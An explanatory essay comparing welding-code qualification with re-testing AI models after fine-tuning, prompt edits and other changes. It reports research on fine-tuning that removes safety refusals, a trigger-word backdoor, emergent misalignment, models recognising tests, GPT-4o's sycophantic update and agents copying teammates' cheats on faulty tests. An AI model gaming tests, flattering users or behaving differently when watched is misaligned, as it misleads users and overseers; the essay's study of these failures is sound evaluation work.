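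DNFSB (2025) objected because the canisters have to hold helium, and the contractor acknowledged that visual inspection couldn't find the smallest flaw that would let a harmful amount escape. The board's staff did accept that the qualification tests, visual inspection and a lower permitted stress in the design together gave reasonable assurance that the welds were strong enough.

The contractor had pointed to about 400 successful automated welds on another type of canister at Hanford. But in September 2024, a leak test on one of those canisters found a hole through the metal beside a weld. DNFSB's staff thought the heat of welding had probably opened a flaw already present in that piece of metal, so tests on other pieces could not have ruled it out. They recommended checking the new canisters for helium leaks while the capsules still need cooling, and surveying the outside of the canisters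 for contamination throughout storage.

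## Which changes to an AI model undo its test results

A welding shop that wants to lower its preheat or join a different steel can look up in Section IX whether it needs a new test. Anyone writing similar rules for AI models must first decide which part of an AI system corresponds to the welding procedure and which to the welder.

### What would count as the procedure and the welder

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions. It fine-tunes an existing model on its own records, writes a system prompt and connects the chatbot to its appointment calendar. The hospital is the operator, the business that puts the model to use. Several parts of this arrangement could correspond to the welding procedure or the welder, and the choice determines what a certificate would cover.

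| Candidate | Why it fits | The certificate would cover | It would stay valid even if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure: the training recipe | The hospital can follow it again | Every model trained by that recipe | one training run went badly |
| Procedure: the checkpoint | The weights turn each question into an answer | One set of weights and its exact copies | the hospital rewrote the system prompt |
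| Procedure: the whole deployed system | It includes every condition the hospital controls | The chatbot that patients use | patients began asking new kinds of questions |
| Welder: the training run | It carries out the recipe, well or badly | The one model that the run produced | the hospital added a tool |
| Welder: the model | It carries out the system prompt | Its answers under any system prompt within stated limits | a permitted system prompt led to bad answers |
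| Welder: the operator | It chooses the settings and watches the results | The hospital's competence to adapt and run chatbots | the hospital received a faulty model |

Treating the recipe as the procedure and each training run as the welder comes closest to Section IX. The hospital could reuse a recipe for years, like a WPS, and test each run separately. Developers would probably prefer to treat the model as the welder, because one test could then cover thousands of customers, much as a qualified welder may use any of the shop's procedures within limits. That works only if the model behaves about the same under every permitted system prompt. Certifying the whole deployed system would require the fewest assumptions, but the certificate would lapse most often.

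### Losing safety training to ten examples

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether these refusals survive fine-tuning. They gave 330 harmful instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2, and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. Both tested models are long out of date, but later work has had to start from these results.

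| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| Ten conversations that train obedience, with no harmful content | 0% to 87.3% | 0% to 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary set | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

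Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Its harmfulness rate was 87.0 per cent after fifty examples and 91.8 per cent after a hundred, so most of the damage came from the first ten. A rule that allowed fifty new examples before a re-test would not have caught this damage. A rule based on the content of the examples would have missed the ten obedience conversations, because none of the screening tools the researchers tried flagged them.

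The results for Alpaca and Dolly matter more for a business like the hospital, because they show an unintended loss of safety. Training with larger adjustments at each step, or fewer examples per step, generally did more harm. Mixing in examples of refusals helped but didn't fully restore the model's original safety. With a hundred refusals added to a hundred harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0 per cent, more than twelve times its original rate.

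Repeating the original evaluation may not reveal the damage. Qi and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they contained three particular words. It scored 4.2 per cent on the ordinary test and 63.3 per cent on the same test with those words added.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the intentions of a model's developers or users. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions it had picked afterwards for their interesting results,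 and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions it had chosen in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate because the team did not select those 48 questions for their results.

OpenAI researchers also misaligned a model by training it on wrong advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After the car-maintenance training, they asked the model for ways to make money quickly, and its list began with robbing a bank. Training on correct advice did not cause misalignment. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so a reviewer who only skims the training data could miss the more harmful errors. Both *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* and Balcells Obeso and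 colleagues (October 2026) report that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

A list of essential variables for fine-tuning would need some explanation of this effect, just as the welding list needed metallurgy. Wang and colleagues think that fine-tuning strengthens a "toxic persona" the model picked up from its original training text. They found a matching pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity. Amplifying it made the ordinary model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions less so. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns in four other models. If this explanation holds up, a developer could monitor a few internal signals after fine-tuning on any data.

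Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the original model's activity partly predicted its later behaviour. Li and colleagues' result is more useful for a code because it suggests where to look after a change. But their method ranks prompts once the data are known to be bad, and doesn't show whether a new dataset is safe.

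Their other results make the persona explanation look incomplete. When they rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, the effect fell by an average of 52.5 per cent, even though the content was the same. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code. Removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse.

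Some of the reported effect may come from incidental features of the data or the scoring. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless but odd preferences and judged 4.5 to 5.9 per cent of coherent answers misaligned. Another team had reported 4.0 per cent for models fine-tuned on insecure code. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples completely reversed the misalignment from insecure code, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar quick recovery that depended largely on a difference in response length between the two datasets.

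Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained each model on insecure code twice, using different random seeds (a seed fixes chance details such as the order of the examples), and compared it with a version trained on secure code. Only two models became misaligned in both runs, and three more did in one run. When trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned.

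They also found what looks like a welding variable with a limit. Training on insecure code took 40 steps, but DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest open model they tested, had learned at least 93 per cent of the task by step 8 without measurable misalignment, so stopping there would have avoided the problem. However, the last safe step ranged from 8 to 36 across the models, and for one model it was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. A developer would therefore have to find the stopping point again for every run, whereas a welding shop can look up a preheat limit in a book.

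### How much one recipe varies from run to run

Welders following one WPS produce slightly different welds, so ASME tests each welder. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) measures the equivalent variation in fine-tuning. It defines a model recipe as everything that determines the result of training except chance: the starting model, the data, the training procedure and settings, the software, and the rules for what may vary at random. A checkpoint is one sample of what the recipe can produce.

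They ran each of 36 recipes 59 times, for 2,124 runs in all. Each run trained a model to detect made-up answers, and a run failed if its accuracy, averaged over the made-up and the genuine answers, was below 70 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent. In one recipe, most runs scored about 97 per cent, but 12 of the 59 failed, and several of those did no better than guessing. The average for that recipe was 88.4 per cent, but almost no individual run scored close to that.

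Someone who downloads a model usually can't find out about such failures. Choi and colleagues sampled 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and looked for the "model card" that describes each one. Only three cards reported results from more than one training run, and none reported how often training failed. Two cards described the released model as the best of three.

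One proposal is to add a "recipe card". Before any training, the developer fixes the passing score, the number of runs, the highest tolerable failure rate, and the acceptable risk of wrongly approving the recipe. The developer then counts every run, including those it would normally discard. The card gives an upper bound on the recipe's failure rate, and the claim is "established" only if that bound is no higher than the tolerable rate.

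The calculation is simple when no run fails. If a recipe fails in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that *N* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a recipe that fails one time in ten, the chance of 22 straight passes is:

0.9^22 = 0.098

With a tolerated failure rate of 10 per cent and a 10 per cent risk of wrong approval, a recipe needs at least 22 clean runs. The upper bound on its failure rate is 37 per cent after five clean runs and 1 − 0.1^(1/59), or 3.8 per cent, after 59. A recipe with three failures in 59 runs has an observed failure rate of only 5 per cent, but its upper bound is 11 per cent, so the runs do not establish that its true failure rate is within the 10 per cent limit.

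By this standard, nine of the 36 recipes passed. If the researchers had required only an average score above 70 per cent, they would have approved 27, and 15 of those failed more than one run in ten.

ASME requires only one passing coupon to qualify a procedure. Under a similar rule, a training recipe that fails one run in five would qualify four times out of five. One coupon is more defensible in welding because the same steel, electrode and heat input produce much the same metal each time, and the welder's own test deals with most of the remaining variation. For AI models, a recipe card could serve as the procedure test, and a check on each finished model could serve as the welder's test. Choi and colleagues recommend both.

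A recipe's test results don't carry over to new data. A recipe using BERT-base, a small language model, had no failures in 59 runs on question-answering data, but the same procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue and 5 of 29 on summaries. The researchers adapted four recipes to these two tasks, and all eight of the resulting recipes failed in at least 17 per cent of runs. A hospital that follows a published recipe with its own records is also using new data, so the published results don't carry over to its model.

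These failure rates come from small models doing a narrow task, and they measure accuracy rather than safety, so they shouldn't be applied to chatbots. Schreiber and Goldstein's split results do suggest that safety can also vary between runs. Fifty-nine runs took less than seven minutes for BERT-base and about 2.6 hours for the largest model, but nobody could afford to train a leading chatbot from scratch 59 times. An outsider also has no way to confirm that a developer counted every failed run, just as an Authorized Inspector would struggle to catch invented results in a PQR.

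### Certifying that an update stayed within its declared scope

When a shop qualifies a new procedure for stainless steel, its carbon steel procedure stays the same, because each procedure is a separate document. But a model uses one set of weights for every subject, so fine-tuning the hospital's chatbot to improve its medical answers may also change its answers about billing.

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a way to test for this. Before training, the developer specifies which inputs the update is meant to affect, such as medical questions. They call this set the declared change envelope. The developer publishes a hash of the specification, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text, so it can't redraw the envelope later to fit the results. After training, it gives the old and new models the same questions and counts the changed answers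 outside the envelope:

leakage = changed answers outside the envelope / all answers outside the envelope

The certificate states that leakage is no higher than a chosen tolerance, with a limited chance of being wrong. The test only compares two models, so it can be run without knowing the correct answers, but it also counts an improvement outside the envelope as leakage.

Suppose the tolerance is 2 per cent and the acceptable chance of error is 5 per cent. If leakage really were 2 per cent, the chance of seeing 149 unchanged answers in a row would be:

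0.98^149 = 0.049

Any valid method needs at least about 149 samples, even for a perfectly contained update. An operator will want to watch the results come in and stop as soon as they look good, but this makes a wrong certificate more likely. In a simulation where leakage was exactly 2 per cent, recalculating a standard statistical bound every five samples produced wrong certificates 33 per cent of the time. Usama and Qadir use tests that stay valid whenever the operator stops. One needs 172 samples for a contained update, and the other needs 451 but covers every tolerance at once.

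Their experiments used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. One update fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on 2,000 medical exam questions. Its accuracy on medical questions rose by 2.2 points. The update changed 22.1 per cent of the medical answers, but also 9.9 per cent of the answers to everything else. Medical questions made up only 18.4 per cent of the total, so two-thirds of all the changed answers were outside medicine. (The paper's introduction speaks of a medical update that rewrites a tenth of a model's legal answers. The 9.9 per cent is an average over all the non-medical questions.)

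This update would probably have passed an ordinary re-test, because accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points. But 7.7 per cent of the non-medical answers had switched between right and wrong, with slightly more becoming right than becoming wrong.

Another update taught the model to classify science and technology news as "Business". The updated model did so for most of the articles, but it also changed 21.8 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions. In the training questions, Business was always option C and science always option D, and the model had partly learned to choose C. Shuffling the options during training cut that figure to 7.9 per cent. A list of essential variables could easily omit the order of the answer options, as ASME's committee long omitted the effect of weaving on toughness tests.

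The subject of an update also did not show which other answers it would change. Usama and Qadir tried to predict which answers outside the envelope would change, using a written description of the update and the similarity of each question to the training data. Both methods did about as well as guessing. A short trial run of the training predicted the changes much better in most cases. The similarity result seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that closeness to the training data matters, although their study looked at malicious answers to open-ended prompts and measured closeness differently.

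Leakage did closely follow how far the update moved the model's probabilities for the answer options on questions outside the envelope, with a correlation of 0.94 across 256 trained versions and several training methods. This measure is the nearest AI equivalent so far to the energy meter on a welding machine, because it works whatever combination of settings produced the change. But it measures only the size of the shift, and a small shift can be more dangerous than a large one.

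A developer can also reduce leakage during training by penalising the model for departing from its old answers on a sample of other questions. A strong penalty cut the medical update's leakage from 9.9 to 1.4 per cent, but it also removed part of the medical improvement. The update then qualified for a 5 per cent certificate after 650 samples.

The certificate has serious gaps. Because it gives an average, it can hide a small category in which nearly everything has changed. One fact-editing update leaked only 5.3 per cent overall but changed about 90 per cent of the answers in a group of closely related questions. The allowances also add up, so twenty successive updates with 5 per cent leakage each bring the total to 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. Section IX avoids this by measuring every change from the original coupon, and an AI developer could compare each new version with the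 one it first tested. The largest gap is that no update qualified for a certificate for open-ended chat, which is how most people use these models.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

Chat was the problem because even an unchanged model can reply differently to the same prompt. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group slightly affects how it rounds numbers. When Usama and Qadir changed the group size, 21.4 per cent of one model's chat replies and 11.4 per cent of another's changed in substance, according to an AI judge. A re-test of a chatbot has to compare rates of bad behaviour rather than individual replies, since many replies will differ anyway.

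The system prompt has a more direct effect. Qi and colleagues used a different system prompt with each dataset, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate before any fine-tuning was 1.8 per cent with one prompt and 5.5 per cent with another.

Changing a chatbot's instructions can do damage. In February 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI added an instruction to the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that users spotted the instruction because xAI makes the prompts public, and the company removed it.

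In a second, worse incident on July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later explained that it had updated code "upstream" of the chatbot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's statement that the update had unexpectedly brought back "a set of deprecated instructions" affecting how Grok interpreted users' posts. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, these instructions led Grok to copy the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

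KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the cause of the posts was "independent of the underlying language model". xAI had an interest in protecting the model's reputation, and the model must at least have been capable of producing the posts. But if xAI's account is right, a certificate for the checkpoint would have stayed valid for all 16 hours, while a certificate for the whole deployed system would have lapsed when the update went live.

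A rule requiring a new test after every change to the system prompt works only if someone notices the change. xAI says it didn't expect the update to change Grok's instructions, so the rule might not have triggered a test. A welding shop can likewise miss a change if a supplier sends the wrong electrodes. An AI operator could guard against this by recording the complete text that reaches the model and comparing it before and after every software release.

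Giving a model new tools changes the harm its mistakes can cause. If the hospital's chatbot can only write text, a misunderstanding produces a wrong reply that the patient may question. Once it can edit the calendar, the same misunderstanding can cancel an appointment. A web search tool also gives the model text that no earlier evaluation contained.

Operators also often compress a model through quantisation, which rounds each weight to fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. This involves no new training data. Usama and Qadir tested a different disturbance, adding tiny random changes to two models, and 23 and 28 per cent of the chat replies changed in substance. They also proved that a small enough disturbance can flip a multiple-choice answer only where the model's top two options were nearly tied. Light quantisation probably also acts mostly on such near-ties. Heavier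 rounding could have a larger effect, which an operator would have to measure.

### Sorting the changes into welding's three classes

A developer could assign changes in an AI model to Section IX's essential, supplementary essential and nonessential classes, but few of them fit well.

| Change | Nearest welding class | Where the fit fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new data | Essential | The amount and subject of the data don't show how much will change |
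| Training for longer | Essential beyond a tested limit | The safe limit differs between models and even between runs |
| Repeating the same training | No new test | One recipe failed about one run in five |
| Order of the answer options in the training data | Nonessential | It caused nearly two-thirds of one update's leakage |
| Editing the system prompt | Nonessential for a spelling correction, essential for a new instruction | One old instruction can change the tone of every reply |
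| Adding a tool | Supplementary essential, where the system can act without approval | The risk depends on what else the tool can reach |
| Quantisation | Supplementary essential, where close calls matter | The effect depends on the model and the degree of rounding |
| Group size on the server | Nonessential | It changes the substance of many chat replies |

The supplementary class also depends on the vessel's construction code. An AI code would need a similar rule for which uses are dangerous enough to require stricter testing.

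A bigger obstacle is that AI models have no equivalent of a P-number, a group within which one test result carries over. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared how eight open-weight models responded to the same 13 fine-tuning datasets. It scored each model from 0 (no increase in bad behaviour) to 1 (the worst possible result). The averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

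A model's family did little to predict its result. Qwen3-32B scored 0.197, far above the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Gemma-3-12B scored 0.220 and Gemma-4-31B only 0.079, yet Gemma-4-31B had a large increase in deception. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these differences may be chance. They also suspect that their training method reached fewer parts of Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual design. If so, identical settings can train different models differently, which is another reason not to apply one model's result to another.

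Size isn't a reliable way to group models either. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility, while Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The two results may be compatible, since Schreiber and Goldstein found the strongest effects in models with more than 200 billion weights, and Domingues and colleagues tested none above 70 billion.

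Welding codes also reduce the number of tests by letting a difficult case cover easier ones. Schreiber and Goldstein found evidence against a possible AI equivalent, the assumption that a model with a better safety record can tolerate more fine-tuning. In their study, models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more.

Datasets may be easier to group than models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 27, 35 and 27 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues also found that training on medical and financial advice changed models internally in similar ways, while training on code changed them differently. A developer might one day be able to test one advice dataset and apply the result to others with the same format. For now, these groups cover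 only data that researchers made harmful on purpose, so they would not include a hospital's records.

Until someone finds groups within which test results carry over, the safest rule is to treat every change to the weights or the instructions as essential, meaning that it requires a new test. George Fratcher called a similar rule in ASME's 1941 edition impractical. The rule would be less of a burden for AI developers because they can rerun an automated evaluation overnight. But the evaluation would have to be broad. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions most researchers use, but a larger test showed they had become more discriminatory.

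## What a passed test shows about a deployed AI model

A developer can repeat a broad evaluation after every change and still miss a serious fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, after its usual checks. The updated chatbot flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI calls this behaviour sycophancy, and it withdrew the update within days.

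### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains GPT-4o partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer gets several scores, called reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

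Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. All of them could therefore have passed under a rule that required a separate test for each change.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally looked good |
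| Safety tests that could block a release | Aimed mostly at harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it compared the versions partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the new version on the same kind of ratings. A good result may have shown little more than that the training had worked. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may enjoy a flattering answer and be worse off for it only after the trial has ended.

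The expert testers came closer to finding the fault. They worried about the model's tone but didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their concerns against good scores and happy users and released the update, but later said the decision to release it was "the wrong call".

The rollout to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If every new instruction counted as an essential variable, Sunday night's fix would itself have needed a new test, so a certification scheme would have to let operators make emergency repairs first and test them afterwards.

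OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said problems with deception, reliability or personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement. It planned an extra trial with volunteers for some updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates in future.

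These changes are sensible, but the new test checks for a fault that OpenAI already knows about and could miss others. Similarly, the inspectors of the Romeoville tower took accurate readings but did not measure the crack.

### What 3,000 clean trials can establish

Even a test aimed at the right behaviour can only show so much, depending on its size. Suppose an evaluator draws *n* independent requests at random from those a model will receive in use, and the model handles every one correctly. The calculation works as it does for Choi and colleagues' recipe cards, with requests in place of training runs. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate *p* is the value that makes the chance of a perfect result 5 per cent:

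(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1 per cent. A model that people use ten million times a day could therefore fail 10,000 times a day and still be consistent with the test result. Its true failure rate might be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the evaluator would need 30 million clean trials.

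Published safety tests are usually far smaller than that. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 election prompts in a test. Half were harmful requests, such as asking for election misinformation, and half were legitimate. If the prompts are treated as a random sample, 600 clean results give an upper bound of 0.5 per cent on the failure rate, and the 300 harmful requests alone give 1 per cent. Real users presumably don't make harmful requests half the time, so neither figure bounds the failure rate in ordinary use.

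### Why six strips of steel are enough

By the same reasoning, the tests of a half-inch weld coupon seem to show very little. If a shop knew only that six strips had passed, the exact 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39 per cent.

ASME can rely on six strips because metallurgists know that a weld's strength changes only gradually within the qualified range. This reasoning fails when a weld meets conditions the metallurgists didn't assume, such as hydrogen at Romeoville and deeper beams at Northridge. The tension test also measures how much strength the strip has to spare, which a simple pass wouldn't show. A strip that has to carry 25,200 pounds and breaks at 30,000 has a margin of 4,800 pounds.

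Software engineers rarely have a comparable theory. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that testers cannot assume continuity in software, because software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events. A steel vessel that holds at 300 pounds per square inch should also hold at 200. But a chatbot that refuses a thousand harmful requests may comply with the next one because it contains three particular words, as Qi and colleagues' specially trained model did.

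Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a tester can conclude from a long run without failures. If the tester starts out knowing nothing about a program's reliability and it runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester would first need to watch it run that long without failing. A tester who already has strong reasons to trust the program can manage with less testing, but those reasons need a scientific basis, like the one metallurgy provides for welds.

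In the same year, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion about aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which is about one failure in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate such reliability by testing.

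Testing is easier for AI developers in some ways, because they can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once and often test it faster than people use it. Butler and Finelli accept that a system that receives only one input a day could meet their requirement after 1.32 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But they also point out that somebody has to check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. Nobody could read 30 million chatbot answers. An automated judge that wrongly flagged one good answer in a thousand would produce 30,000 false alarms, and one that missed failures would make the model look safer than it was.

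The argument matters much less for modest claims. A hospital could establish with a few hundred well-chosen trials that its chatbot gives the wrong appointment time in less than 1 per cent of cases, but it could not rule out a once-in-a-billion-conversations disaster the same way.

Updating a model makes it harder to show that the model is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini warn that repairing a program can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable the program could become. The only way they saw to regain confidence was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. An operator that changes its model every month may never run enough trials on one version to support a strong claim about its reliability.

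### Models that recognise tests

The 3/*n* formula also assumes that a model treats test requests like any others. This is doubtful because many models can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. Welders can also recognise a test, although the weld coupons they produce cannot.

The simplest way to measure this ability is to ask models whether a transcript came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of the three big developers scored highest in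 its family, so models released since may well do better.

Asking a model whether it is being tested draws its attention to that possibility, so these scores probably overstate how often models would notice a test on their own. The scores could instead be too low if a model answered dishonestly, which researchers don't yet have a way to check.

Researchers can also read the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs on tests for scheming. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) adds that the model often understood exactly what such a test was for. Li and colleagues also report that Anthropic saw written signs of awareness rise from 20 to 80 per cent while training Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are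 minimums, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

In a third method, researchers train a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on the model's internal activity to see whether it differs between tests and real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes could separate the two in all six models studied, with AUROC scores above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion weights, and finds that the two were easier to separate in larger models. A probe shows only that the information is present in the model, which may not use it.

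The best evidence that models use their awareness of being tested comes from experiments on the internal pattern associated with it. In several that Li and colleagues cite, researchers strengthened or suppressed this pattern and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. A model that recognises a test may behave better, or it may behave worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Researchers do not yet know how often this awareness alters the results of ordinary evaluations.

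It wouldn't have to happen in every case to ruin a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real uses but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99 per cent of 3,000 test requests, only 30 of them can reveal the fault. The chance that the model handles all 30 well is:

0.99^30 = 0.74

About three times out of four, the evaluator would see no failures and calculate an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate, a tenth of the true rate. The evaluator would need about 30,000 requests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

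### Agents that copied a teammate's cheat

A test result can also be misleading if the model was tested alone but works with other models once deployed. Companies now run teams of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with little human direction, and these agents read each other's work.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and report any problem they couldn't solve properly. Working alone, agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time.

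Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout, so a certificate based on how the agents behaved when working alone would not have revealed this difference.

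One sentence in the instructions had a large effect by itself. When Vaid gave lone agents an empty shared record and told them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents given an empty record cheated. An operator could easily write such a sentence as a neutral description of how its software works, and would probably not think to re-test the model after adding it.

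The result doesn't apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test in all of them. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. Vaid also made these problems impossible to solve honestly and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The 94 per cent figure therefore doesn't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, but it does support Vaid's recommendation that evaluations let agents see each other's graded work.

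### Election answers through a different interface

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services on questions that voters ask. It took the wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which made the questions more realistic than invented ones. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9 per cent of October's answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and that 5.9 per cent could have led someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. On how-to-vote questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

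Anthropic objected to how the nonprofit ran the test. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that part of the test used the interface that lets developers connect Claude to their own software. Anthropic said some of its safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results through the website.

The objection is plausible, because some of Anthropic's election safeguards are part of its Claude.ai service and not the model. On Claude.ai, Anthropic adds a system prompt about political neutrality to every conversation and shows a banner that directs people with voting questions to an outside source of up-to-date information. A Meta spokesman raised a similar objection to an earlier election test, calling it "meaningless" because it didn't exactly mirror what people experience with a chatbot (Fortune, 2024).

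But if the nonprofit is right about the website, the missing safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors. Gardner's summary doesn't give separate error rates for the two interfaces, so it doesn't show whether the nonprofit is right. The developer interface also matters because a business that builds a voting guide on Claude may be using the model without the website's protections. A useful certificate would have to name the interface the evaluator tested.

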